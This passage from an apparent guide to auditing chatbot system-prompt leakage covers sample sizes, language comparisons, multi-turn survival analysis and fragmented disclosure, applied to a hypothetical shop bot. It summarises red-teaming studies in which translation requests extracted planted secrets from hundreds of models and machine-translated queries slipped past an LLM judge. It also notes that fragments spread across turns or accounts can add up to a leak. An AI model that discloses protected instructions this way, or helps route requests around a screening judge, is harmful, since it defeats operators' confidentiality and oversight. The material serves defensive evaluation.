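*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested models that researchers had trained to forget certain facts. Hostile English requests recovered the facts 73 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the training method. Plain questions in seven other languages recovered them about 3 per cent of the time (33 of 1,116 replies). The two sets of prompts differed in much more than language, so this gap doesn't show that the facts were harder to recover outside English.

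A paired design avoids the problem by putting the same request into every language and comparing the outcomes one request at a time. When two languages give the same outcome, the pair contains no evidence of a difference. Only the discordant pairs count, in which the request leaks in one language and not in the other. If language made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *d* discordant pairs that all go the same way, the two-sided probability of a split that extreme is

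2 × (1/2)^*d*.

Five such pairs give a p-value of 6.3 per cent and six give 3.1 per cent, so the auditor needs at least six to reach the usual 5 per cent level.

Ten languages give 45 pairwise comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 5 per cent divided by 45, the next below 5 per cent divided by 44, and so on until one fails. Zhou and colleagues applied the method to six planned comparisons. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12 discordant pairs went one way and two went the other, which gives a p-value of 1.3 per cent before correction. The correction raised it to 6.5 per cent, so they did not count the difference as established.

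Pairing would loosen the shop's bound on the average. Its auditor drew different requests in each language, so the 300 tests are independent. If the auditor had put the same 30 requests into ten languages, a request that failed in English would probably fail in most of the others too, much as a repeated prompt does. In the worst case the ten versions would always agree, and 300 clean tests would bound the average at 9.5 per cent instead of 0.99. An auditor who wants both to compare languages and to get a tight bound needs a paired set for the comparison and a larger set of distinct requests for the bound.

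### Checking the translations

A paired design also depends on each prompt making the same request in every language. A common check is to translate each prompt back into the original language and compare the two texts. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of six languages, combined three checks: automatic quality scores, native speakers' ratings of 50 prompts per language, and a second round of judging on back-translated text.

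Automatic checks of translated prompts can reject sound prompts and pass faulty ones. Zhou and colleagues had a model judge whether each translated prompt kept its original intent, and it rejected 24 copyright prompts that were still in their original English. Their analysis needed every version of a request to pass, so all 28 copyright requests that reached this stage dropped out. Of the 300 requests they had sampled, 190 remained. Faulty translations also get through. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), native speakers rated 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts and found 11 per cent flawed, although the test set's publishers had described it as natively translated. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in how much harder a prompt was in one language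 than in another, so flawed translations mostly distort the results for individual prompts.

The shop's sample is small enough for a native speaker to read all 30 prompts in each language. If three of the Thai prompts turn out not to be requests for the system prompt, only 27 tests count, and the Thai bound rises from 9.5 to 10.5 per cent.

A faithful translation may still be easier or harder for the model than the original. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) used a second model to rate its translations, and 99.6 per cent kept their meaning, but the paper notes that such checks do not establish equal difficulty. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, which reports a joint test by government AI institutes. They translated more than 6,000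 prompts, had native speakers check them, and concluded that literal translation is not enough. For example, English names left in a prompt turn it into a mixed-language message. The researchers would prefer to rewrite prompts for each culture but admit that the rewritten versions are hard to keep equivalent.

Prompts written by native speakers are closer than translations to what a Finnish or Thai customer would type, but they have no exact counterparts in the other languages, so the auditor can't pair them. The shop's auditor could use translated prompts to compare languages and a separate set written by native speakers to estimate the leak rate within each language.

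### Refusals and misunderstandings

If a bot doesn't understand a request, it won't leak anything in reply, and the detector will record a clean test. In the institutes' joint test, the models produced more gibberish and invented content in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in better-resourced languages. In Malay and Cantonese they mixed in words from similar languages, which makes detection harder if the auditor calibrated the detector on one language at a time. The institutes added a third label for replies that fitted neither of the original categories. The shop's auditor could use a similar label for replies that don't answer the message, and leave them out of the count of clean tests.

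A model that gives fewer unsafe replies in a less common language hasn't always misunderstood the prompts. Of the 61 model configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, 22 gave unsafe replies most often in English. In the Grok family, the unsafe rate averaged 22.0 per cent in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. The researchers had a model sort Grok's safe replies into genuine refusals and failures to understand, and only 2.2 per cent were failures. Correcting for these changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point.

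Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini what each mixed-language prompt was requesting, and it got both parts right for 70 per cent of them. When they kept only the requests that Gemini had understood, the Spanish gap shrank from 5.3 to 4.6 points and the Chinese gap grew from 5.3 to 6.0. They treat this as a secondary check because language affects which prompts a model understands. Removing the misunderstood prompts leaves an easier set in some languages than in others, so the languages are no longer compared on the same kinds of request. An auditor should report the results with and without the misunderstood prompts.

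Kaur recommends a more direct control, a copy of the bot that is known to leak, with the results counted separately for each language. If only 24 of the 30 Thai requests get the discount rule out of the copy, the Thai bound is calculated from 24 tests and rises to 11.7 per cent. It also helps to ask ordinary questions in each language, because a bot that refuses too many harmless prompts could pass a leak audit in Thai while being useless to Thai customers. In the study of reasoning-guided translation, Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless prompts in all 11 languages other than English.

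### What ten clean languages imply

By the zero-count formula, the shop's results support three different claims:

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| The leak rate in one language chosen in advance | 9.5% |
| The average leak rate over the ten languages, equally weighted | 0.99% |
| Ten separate leak rates, with all ten bounds correct at once | 16.2% |

A shop would most like to publish the second bound, but readers could easily mistake it for a limit on each language. The average leak rate would be 0.99 per cent if nine languages never leaked and a tenth leaked 9.9 per cent of the time. The 30 tests in that tenth language already limit its rate to 9.5 per cent, so the pooled result adds nothing to what the shop knows about any single language.

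The third bound uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent error equally among the ten languages. Each language gets 0.5 per cent, so the bound becomes 1 − 0.005^(1/30), or 16.2 per cent. The correction is necessary if the auditor intends to publish a bound for every language that shows no leaks. If all ten languages leaked at 9.6 per cent, at least one would show no leaks in its 30 tests in about four audits out of ten. Without the correction, the auditor would then publish a false bound of 9.5 per cent for that language.

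An auditor can avoid the correction by deciding before testing to publish only the sentence "no language leaks more than 9.5 per cent of the time", and only if none of the ten languages leaks in its 30 tests. The published sentence would be false only if some language leaked more often than that and still passed all 30 of its tests, which happens at most one time in twenty. An auditor who did not commit to this before testing should report 16.2 per cent.

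Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the leakage rate in one language is below 1 per cent takes 299 clean tests, or 2,990 for all ten languages. With the Bonferroni correction, it takes 528 tests per language, or 5,280 in total.

### Pooling, traffic weights and hierarchical models

The pooled bound is the right one for the average leakage rate across languages. It is a good guide to each language only if the languages leak at similar rates, and ten zeros are not enough to show that.

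Weighting the languages equally is also a choice. Suppose 70 per cent of extraction attempts arrive in English and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine languages. Most of the weighted average then depends on the shop's 30 English tests. In the worst case that fits the clean results, all the leaking is in English, so the bound on the weighted average is 0.7 × 9.5 per cent, or about 6.7 per cent. If the auditor had divided the 300 tests in proportion to the attempts, with 210 in English and 10 in each other language, the weighted bound would again be 0.99 per cent, but the bound for each of the other languages would be 26 per cent.

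Traffic weights suit a shop that wants to estimate how many leaks to expect from the attempts it normally gets. A determined attacker can choose whichever language works best, so to assess that threat the shop needs the bound for its weakest language instead.

A hierarchical model is a compromise between ten separate estimates and one pooled estimate. It assumes that the ten languages' leak rates come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the results, and moves each language's estimate towards the common average, with larger moves for languages with fewer tests. *Knowing When to Stop* calls this partial pooling. Suppose the system prompt had leaked in 3 of 30 tests in Thai and in none of the 30 tests in each of the other nine languages. Thai's own rate would be 10 per cent and the pooled rate 1 per cent. If the model gave the common average as much weight as 30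 tests, it would estimate (3 + 0.3)/60, or 5.5 per cent, for Thai and 0.3/60, or 0.5 per cent, for each of the others.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model of this kind for groups of related topics. It then combines the groups, weighting each by how often people ask about it, and allows the weights to be uncertain. A shop that is unsure how many extraction attempts arrive in each language could weight its languages the same way.

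The main assumption is that, before testing, the auditor has no reason to expect any particular language to differ from the others. If the shop's filter has word lists for nine languages but none for Thai, that assumption is false, and the model will underestimate the extra leakage in Thai by about half. The auditor could instead model the languages without a word list separately.

The models also need some leaks to estimate how much the languages differ. With no leaks in any language, the answer depends mostly on what the auditor assumed at the start. If the model assumes that languages are nearly identical, each one gets a bound close to 0.99 per cent. If it assumes they are unrelated, each gets a bound close to 9.5 per cent. The shop would learn little from such a model. NIST tested related statistical models on benchmark results from 22 language models and found that they gave narrower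 intervals than simpler methods but required more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. Those benchmarks had plenty of right and wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues had 1.9 million responses for the model they used to separate prompt difficulty from language difficulty.

### Telling 1 per cent from 5 per cent

Showing that one language is worse than another takes many more tests than the shop ran. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between two leak rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 5 per cent level, an auditor needs roughly

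*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

tests in each language. For rates of 1 and 5 per cent, that is 7.85 × 0.0574/0.0016, or about 280. Ten languages would need 2,800 tests, and about 6,000 if the auditor wanted to compare every language with every other and corrected for all 45 comparisons. A paired design can need fewer if the same requests tend to leak in both languages.

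With 30 tests per language, the shop could detect only very large differences. If English had no leaks, another language would need at least six, a rate of 20 per cent, for the difference to be significant in an exact test. A language with a true leak rate of 5 per cent would show no leaks in about one audit in five.

### A retrieval audit in five languages

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, ran a paired comparison in five languages. They tested a chatbot that answers from documents it looks up, and measured leaks of personal data from those documents, so their results are not evidence about system prompts. Each of their 100 invented English documents contained one invented personal detail. In 40 documents, the detail was a name or an address, which the chatbot's output filter could not reliably recognise because it looked for patterns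 such as phone numbers. They wrote three extraction requests in English for each document and translated them into Chinese, German, Arabic and Swahili. A document counted as leaking in a language if any of the three requests in that language made the chatbot reveal the detail.

They ran the test first with only the output filter, and then with a judge as well, a language model that reads each question and blocks suspicious ones:

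| Language of the question | Documents leaked, output filter only | Documents leaked, with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| English | 35 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| German | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Arabic | 30 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Chinese | 25 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Swahili | 17 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

English had the most leaks with the output filter alone and none once the judge was in place, while Swahili went from the fewest to the most. The ranking of languages therefore depended on the defence as well as the model. The zeros are limited evidence of a low leak rate, since finding no leaks in 40 documents gives an exact upper bound of 7.2 per cent.

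Because the 40 documents are the same in every language, the exact paired test applies. English had no leaks, so all seven documents that leaked in Swahili count against Swahili, giving a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6 per cent. The three Arabic leaks give a p-value of 25 per cent, which is not significant. If the auditor planned to compare English with all four other languages, a Bonferroni correction would raise the Swahili figure to 6.3 per cent. Swahili and Arabic don't differ significantly from each other either, however many documents leaked in both. The results suggest a weakness in Swahili, and a larger sample could settle the question.

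The cause of the weakness is less clear. The judge blocked every English question but only 77 per cent of the Swahili ones. Li and colleagues suspect that machine translation removed the wording that made some questions look like extraction attempts, so the judge let them through and the chatbot, which could see the relevant document, still answered them. They used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as translator, judge and chatbot, so they could not separate the effects of the three roles. A different judge model blocked 1,498 of the 1,500 questions across all five languages, which suggests that the Swahili gap was specific to the first judge. They did not check how many harmless questions the second judge would also have blocked.

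The translations were also poor. Qwen kept the document's identifying name or number intact in only 70 to 73 per cent of non-English questions. Li and colleagues say their results don't extend to questions written by native speakers, which they consider the more realistic threat. Still, if the shop's service screens incoming messages, the auditor should test the screening in every language, because a screen that stops every English attempt may stop far fewer in another language.

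### Why the Nevan study cannot rank languages

In the Nevan project, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues planted a secret code in the system prompts of 363 models and got 296 to disclose it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, sent the requests. The project later added four newly released models, which brought the total to 300 captures. Of these, 170 involved a language other than English, including 119 that involved French. The remaining 51 were spread across 32 other languages, led by Korean with seven and Turkish with four.

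These counts don't show that French works better than Korean. The campaign began by asking every model for a translation into French, which captured 116 models. After each method, the agent removed the captured models from the queue and tried the next method on the rest. If French and Korean requests would each have worked on the same 200 models, whichever language the agent tried first would get 200 captures and the other none.

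The agent tried most of the other languages much later, when it was working alone. By then about 110 reachable models were left, all of which had resisted the French request and several English methods. Requests involving languages other than French captured 47 of them, but a count of first captures can't show how well those languages would have worked on the full list. The researcher and the agent then held 544 more conversations with 52 of the hardest models, using language-based methods, and captured none. This doesn't show that language stops mattering, because the queue had already selected the models most likely to resist.

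The label "non-English" also combines two of the four languages in a test. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues apply it to any request that is written in another language or asks for a translation or paraphrase into one, so an English message that asks for a French reply counts as French. They warn that the French total doesn't rank the languages. To rank them, they describe a full grid that tries every method in every language on every model, in random or balanced order, with repeats and confidence intervals.

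They call a failure to capture a model "one-way evidence". A capture proves that the model disclosed its secret at least once, because the detector looks for an exact copy of the code, but a failure shows only that the model resisted the methods they tried. They add that the 50 models that were never captured resisted the methods that worked on the others, which suggests that these models follow their system prompts more strictly. That seems fair as a rough comparison, since the agent made far more attempts on these models than on those that leaked at the first request. But the number of attempts varied between models and the agent adapted as it went, so the zero-count formula can't be used to bound the leak rate.

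The remaining 17 models returned errors or could not reply in text. Some handled only audio, some were no longer available, and some required proof of age. Counting them as models that did not leak gives a capture rate of 296 of 363, or 81.5 per cent. Excluding them gives 296 of 346, or 85.5 per cent. Counting them all as leaks gives 86.2 per cent, so "eight in ten" is a fair summary in every case. Errors matter more when they occur in a single language. If 10 of the shop's 30 Thai tests had failed, the Thai bound would have risen from 9.5 to 13.9 per cent.

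## Testing conversations of different lengths

The shop's 300 single-turn tests all stop after the first reply, but a customer who gets a refusal can keep typing. The 50 five-turn conversations provide evidence about the later turns. How well that evidence applies to conversations of other lengths depends on how the risk of a leak changes as a conversation goes on.

### From one turn to a whole conversation

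The per-turn hazard is the probability of a first leak at a given turn, if none has occurred before it. Write *h*₁ for the hazard at turn 1, *h*₂ for the hazard at turn 2, and so on. A conversation gets through turn 1 without a leak with probability 1 − *h*₁. Of the conversations that do, a share 1 − *h*₂ also get through turn 2, so the chance of getting through both is (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂). The conversation-level leak rate, which is the probability of at least one leak in *T* turns, is therefore

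*L*(*T*) = 1 − (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*_T).

The formula doesn't require the turns to be independent, because each hazard is conditional on the earlier turns. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) uses the same relation to study how long a model keeps to a correct answer while a user disputes it.

With a constant hazard of 0.5 per cent, the leak rate over 20 turns is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5 per cent. Here are two other invented bots for comparison:

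| Hazard | Leak rate, 1 turn | 5 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% at every turn | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% at turn 1, rising by 0.1 points a turn | 0.1% | 1.5% | 19.1% |
| 2% at turn 1, then 0.05% at every turn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The bot with the rising hazard looks best after one turn and after five, and is the worst of the three by turn 20.

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) reports enough detail to calculate hazards for a different kind of failure. Jamil and Schmitt wrote 500 three-turn conversations in which a seriously ill user announces a plan to treat themselves and keeps asking about medicines, then ran each one on eight models. The first reply was unsafe in 26 per cent of the 4,000 conversations. Of the 2,915 that began with a fully safe reply, 1,565 turned unsafe at turn 2, a hazard of 53.7 per cent. Another 224 of the remaining 1,350 did so at turn 3, a hazard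 of 16.6 per cent. The formula combines these two hazards into 1 − 0.463 × 0.834, or 61.4 per cent, which matches the share of the 2,915 conversations that turned unsafe by turn 3.

The hazard is easy to confuse with the share of bad replies at each turn, but that share also includes conversations that had already failed. In the same data, 53.1 per cent of all turn-3 replies were unsafe, about three times the hazard. Of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at turn 2, 495 went back to a safe reply at turn 3, but by then the user had the advice. Similarly, a shop's bot that discloses the discount rule at turn 2 has leaked it, even if it refuses to discuss the rule at turn 3.

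The overall hazard can fall from turn to turn even if the bot's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose a tenth of conversations have a hazard of 30 per cent at every turn and the others never leak. The overall hazard is 3 per cent at turn 1. By turn 5 most of the risky conversations have already leaked, so the hazard among those that haven't leaked is 0.8 per cent.

### What "longer" can mean

A long conversation has more turns than a short one and more text for the model to read before it replies. The user has also had more chances to ask for the system prompt and may have learned from earlier refusals. An auditor who finds more leaks in 20-turn conversations than in single messages can't tell which of these differences is responsible.

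The following designs separate them. Each differs from the one above it in a single respect:

| Design | Turns | Text before the last request | Extraction requests | User adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 1 | short | 1 | no |
| Padded request | 1 | long | 1 | no |
| Late request | 5 | long | 1 | no |
| Scripted requests | 5 | long | 5 | no |
| Adaptive requests | 5 | long | 5 | yes |

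In the padded design, the auditor puts neutral text, such as a pasted product description, in front of the request. In the late design, the same amount of text is spread over four ordinary exchanges about deliveries, and the request comes at turn 5. The bot's own replies count towards the total, so the padding has to match their length too. The scripted design replaces the four neutral turns with extraction requests of similar length. (Whether five requests in one chat find more than five requests in separate chats is a question about how to compare attack methods, and it needs its own calculation.)

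Neutral filler for the shop should not mention prices or cancellation, since either could prompt the bot to bring up the discount unasked. The auditor should also run some conversations that contain only filler, to check whether filler alone causes leaks.

The amount of text in a model's input can greatly affect what it discloses, even if the text is irrelevant. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, used ten-turn conversations to try to extract real email addresses and phone numbers that three open models had seen in training. In some runs, software retrieved two passages from a Wikipedia-based collection and put them before each message, as a chatbot connected to a document store does. When the model saw no earlier turns, the passages cut disclosure by 74 to 83 per cent. Random passages of the same length achieved between 91 and 99.5 per cent of that reduction,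 so almost all of it came from having more text in the input. More text might well have the opposite effect on a confidentiality instruction, making the model more likely to leak its system prompt, which is another reason to test the effect of length separately.

The operator's software also controls how much of the conversation the model receives. With the looked-up passages in place, Khaderi and colleagues found 3.6 to 4.9 times as much disclosure when the model received the full history as when it received only the current message. Keeping one previous turn brought disclosure back to about the full-history level. The shop's auditor should therefore ask how many earlier turns the service sends to the model. If it sends only the last three, a 20-turn conversation gives the model no more history than a four-turn one. Even with no history, the input would still contain the shop's discount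 rule, because the system prompt accompanies every message.

Another weakness of scripts is that turn number and wording change together. In the same experiments, the requests came in the same order in every conversation. Without looked-up passages or history, the largest model disclosed about 1.9 items per conversation, about 1.3 of them around turns 8 to 10. Only the messages at turns 8 and 10 named Enron, the company whose emails held the data, and that wording may explain all of the apparent late rise in the hazard. An auditor can avoid the problem by shuffling the order of requests between conversations, unless later requests only make sense after earlier ones.

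The shop's logs are a poor substitute for these designs. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), an analysis of real multi-turn conversations, points out that a conversation's length is determined as it unfolds rather than assigned by the researcher. People who want the discount rule may stay longer than people tracking a parcel, which would make long chats look riskier, or they may leave as soon as they get it, which would make long chats look safer.

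### Scripted and adaptive conversations

In a scripted conversation, the auditor writes every user message in advance. Jamil and Schmitt sent the same messages in the same order to all eight models, and each model saw its own earlier replies. Any difference in the results therefore came from the models, and another team could send the same script to later versions. Scripted conversations are less realistic, though, because a real attacker would respond to what the bot had just said, while a scripted third message may make no sense after the second reply.

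An adaptive conversation uses a person or another language model to write each message after reading the last reply. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, sets up three levels of adaptation:

- a frozen four-turn script
- a version in which a language model follows the script's order of tactics but rewords each message after seeing the reply
- a version in which the language model chooses its tactics freely

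Comparing the frozen script with the reworded one isolates the effect of fitting the wording to the conversation, and comparing the reworded script with the free version does the same for choosing a tactic in response to a refusal.

The zero-count bound can apply to adaptive conversations only if an automated tester runs them. The test population is then every conversation this tester would produce with fixed instructions and settings. If each conversation starts afresh and the tester keeps no memory between them, 50 conversations without a leak are 50 independent draws. A human tester who learns from the first ten conversations uses that knowledge in the eleventh, so the draws are no longer alike. In either case, the result applies only to the tester used and may not hold for a better one.

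Reports of multi-turn tests often omit details needed to interpret the results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, recommends reporting the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden signals from the safety system, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed task. It does not compare published success rates directly, partly because the studies stop after different numbers of turns. For example, the measured success rate against the bot with the constant hazard would be almost four times as high with a 20-turn limit as with a five-turn limit.

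### Conversations that end early

Some conversations stop before the planned length because the connection drops, the service returns an error or the tester's budget runs out. If such a conversation had not leaked by then, statisticians call it censored, because the auditor doesn't know whether it would have leaked later. Medical trials have the same problem with patients who move away.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, published in 1958, uses these partial records. At each turn, divide the number of first leaks by the number of conversations still running without one. That gives the hazard at that turn. Then multiply the values of (1 − hazard) together, as in the formula for the conversation-level leak rate. Suppose an earlier version of the shop's bot produced these results in 50 conversations:

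| Turn | Still running, no leak yet | First leaks | Cut off after this turn | Hazard | Share without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 9 | 2% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 40 | 2 | 8 | 5% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 93.1% |
| 5 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 4% | 89.4% |

The estimated leak rate over five turns is 10.6 per cent. Counting the 22 interrupted conversations as clean would give 4 out of 50, or 8 per cent, which is too low. Discarding them would give 4 out of 28, or 14.3 per cent, which is too high because it drops their clean turns but keeps every leak.

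The last column is a survival curve, which shows how many leaks there are and when they happen. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses one to compare models over ten turns, counting the first reply below a set safety score as the event, and repeats the comparison at other cut-offs to check that the result doesn't depend on the one chosen. A single leak rate doesn't show this timing. Suppose two bots both leak in 10 per cent of ten-turn conversations, one always at turn 2 and the other always at turn 9. The first is much worse for the shop, because most customers' chats end well before turn 9.

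*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) summarises such curves in one number by adding up the share of targets that have failed by each step. For the two bots, that gives 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. In the paper, each step is an attack strategy, with up to ten strategies per task and at most ten turns per strategy, and a failure is an AI agent completing an illicit task. The paper also estimates hazard ratios, which compare the hazard in one language with the hazard in English for the same task. For the model Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the English hazard, while for Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 times the English hazard.

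Using a single hazard ratio assumes that the ratio stays constant throughout the conversation. Li, Krishnan and Padman tested a similar assumption on nine models over eight rounds of pushback and found that it failed for sudden changes of subject between consecutive messages. Those changes sharply raised the risk of a wrong answer, but by different amounts at different points in the conversation. A shop with leaks to analyse should therefore plot the curve for each language before reducing the comparison to one ratio.

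The Kaplan–Meier method also assumes that interrupted conversations would have gone on to leak at the same rate as the others. This holds when random network faults cause the interruptions. But if the service closes a chat after a suspicious message, the closure is part of its defence. To measure the service as customers experience it, the auditor should count that conversation as having reached turn 5 without a leak, because the customer can't continue it.

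When no conversation leaks, the method needs a different interval. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* recommends the exact binomial limit with an "effective" sample size. With zero failures, that size is the number of subjects still under observation at the end. If faults had cut off 10 of the shop's 50 conversations before turn 5, the effective sample size would be 40, and the upper bound on the five-turn leak rate would rise from 5.8 to 7.2 per cent.

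When there are leaks, the usual software output can also mislead because it draws 95 per cent limits separately for each point on the curve. In a simulation with 200 subjects, *Confidence bands in survival analysis* found that such limits contained the whole true curve only 38.8 per cent of the time. An auditor who wants to make claims about every length from 1 to 20 turns needs simultaneous bands, which are wider. The shop found no leaks, so it doesn't need them. A conversation that has leaked by turn 3 has also leaked by turn 5, so one bound for five turns covers every shorter length.

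### The shop's 50 conversations

All 50 of the shop's conversations ran to turn 5 without a leak. The zero-count bound on the five-turn leak rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8 per cent, for scripts drawn from the auditor's population with the languages equally weighted. Each language has only five conversations, so its bound is 45 per cent. If the shop wanted the bounds for all ten languages to be correct at once, each would be 65 per cent, which is almost useless.

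The 50 conversations contain 250 turns, which can be counted as 250 tests if every turn in every conversation has the same hazard. The upper bound on the hazard is then 1 − 0.05^(1/250), or 1.2 per cent per turn. Over 20 turns, this allows a leak rate of up to 1 − 0.988²⁰, or 21 per cent.

The 21 per cent bound holds under weaker conditions than the 1.2 per cent bound. A 20-turn conversation is four blocks of five turns. If each later block is no riskier than the first, the chance of getting through all four without a leak is at least 0.942⁴, or 79 per cent, however the risk is spread within a block. Differences between conversations can only raise that chance, since those that get through the first block tend to be the safer ones. But the 1.2 per cent bound can fail if conversations differ. If 5 per cent of scripts always leaked at turn 1 and the rest never did, the hazard at turn 1 would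 be 5 per cent, and the audit would still find no leaks about one time in 13.

Neither figure holds if the hazard rises after turn 5. A bot that never leaked in the first five turns of a conversation, and then had a hazard of 10 per cent at each later turn, would pass this audit every time and would leak in 79 per cent of 20-turn conversations. The shop's results put no limit on the hazard at turn 20.

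Late rises do occur in other tasks. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave AI agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent can take one reward at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for two. Over 84,540 runs on eight models, they found three shapes of hazard:

- nearly flat, as with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku
- high at the start and low afterwards, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite
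- two peaks, one early and one late, as with Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small

Extrapolating from the first five steps would have been about right for the first group, too pessimistic for the second and too optimistic for the third. Waiting for a marshmallow is a very different task from keeping a discount rule secret, and several of these models are small and old. The experiment is still good evidence that the shape of the curve varies between models, so an auditor can't assume it. Small changes to the set-up also mattered. Telling an agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of giving in at each step by 8.65.

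The direct remedy is to test longer conversations. By the sample-size formula for clean tests, 59 clean conversations of 20 turns, or 1,180 messages in total, would bound the 20-turn leak rate at 5 per cent. An easier check runs 19 neutral turns followed by one extraction request, so only one message per conversation needs careful writing. This measures the risk at turn 20 after an innocent history, but it would miss any risk that builds up through repeated requests.

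The shop could also limit the length of its chats. If its software ends every chat after five turns, the 5.8 per cent bound covers any single chat of the kinds tested. But a customer could still open four chats in a row, and if each had a 5.8 per cent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would again be 21 per cent.

### Fragments that add up to a leak

A conversation can disclose the discount rule even if no single reply does. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) define a system-prompt leak to include cases where the attacker reconstructs the protected text from several responses, as well as cases where it appears in one. They point out that many existing defences judge each message separately.

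Suppose the shop counts a leak when a customer has learned that threatening to cancel brings a lower price. One conversation might go like this:

| Turn | What the reply discloses | Facts disclosed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0 |
| 2 | the bot can sometimes lower a price | 1 |
| 3 | nothing | 1 |
| 4 | the reduction is ten per cent | 2 |
| 5 | it is for customers who are about to leave | 3 |

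A detector that reads one reply at a time could find no leak in any of the five replies. But the customer has the whole rule by turn 5, so the leak counts toward the hazard at that turn.

To find that turn, the auditor runs the detector on the conversation up to turn 1, then up to turn 2, and so on, and records the first turn at which it flags a leak. For the shop this takes 250 judgments. Jamil and Schmitt gave their judge the full dialogue up to each reply, and its labels agreed with those of two physicians on 94.3 per cent of the 1,200 replies they checked. The judge in *MultiTurnPSB* received only the current message and reply, so it could not have caught a disclosure spread over several turns.

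The transcript should include the customer's messages as well as the bot's, because if a customer guesses a rule in the system prompt and the bot answers "yes", the reply alone doesn't show the leak. Word-overlap scores rise with the length of the text, so they are a bad choice for whole conversations.

Khaderi and colleagues offer a useful pair of counts for this kind of scoring. The first is the number of new items disclosed at each turn, leaving out anything that the model disclosed earlier in the conversation or that was already in its input. The second is the running total of distinct items. They counted real contact details from the models' training data, in base models that no one had trained to chat, so the numbers are not evidence about system prompts. These are the average totals after ten turns, with looked-up passages in the input:

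| Model | Only the current message kept | Full history kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.33 | 1.16 |

The shop's auditor should report the share of conversations that reach the leak criterion as well as the average number of facts disclosed. An average of 1.16 items per conversation could mean that the system disclosed one item in nearly every conversation or many items in a few, so it doesn't give the leak rate.

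Excluding items already in the input removed between 29 and 53 per cent of the raw matches in the main experiment. These were addresses that the model could have copied, mostly from the attacker's first message. The shop's auditor needs a similar rule, but it must still count cases where the bot confirms something the customer wrote. If a customer's message contains the figure of ten per cent, the bot discloses nothing by repeating it while refusing, but it does disclose something by confirming that the figure is right.

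Fragments can also add up across conversations. Across the 200 conversations in each condition, Khaderi and colleagues counted between 107 and 189 distinct items, depending on the model, when the model saw the full history, and between 24 and 62 when it saw only the current message. A customer who learns one part of the discount rule on Monday and another on Tuesday can combine them, even if the service keeps no memory of either chat. Nayan and colleagues' system for detecting spread-out extraction follows one session at a time and does not cover attackers who divide their work between accounts. The shop's auditor can check for this by listing every fact disclosed in any of the 50 conversations. If those facts together reveal the rule, the auditor should report that separately, because the 5.8 per cent bound applies to single conversations.

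A detector may be worse at recognising scattered fragments than a complete disclosure, so it needs labelled examples of both. If it caught only 60 per cent of leaks spread over several replies, the bound on such leaks in five-turn conversations would rise from 5.8 to 9.7 per cent.

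## Comparing single-turn and multi-turn results

The shop's auditor found no leak in 300 single messages and none in 50 five-turn conversations. These results are a poor basis for judging whether single messages or conversations carry the greater risk, so it is easier to start with a chatbot that does leak.

Suppose an audit of another shop's bot finds a leak in 4 per cent of single messages and in 18 per cent of five-turn conversations. Conversations look more than four times as dangerous. But the two rates have different units, since one is a rate per message and the other a rate per five messages. A customer who sends five unrelated requests in five separate chats also gets five chances. If each request leaks 4 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one leak is

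1 − (1 − 0.04)⁵ = 18.5 per cent.

The conversations therefore did no better at eliciting leaks than five separate messages. The difference between the two rates is not evidence that the bot weakens during a chat, so the audit gives an operator no reason to try to fix such a problem.

### Retrying the same request

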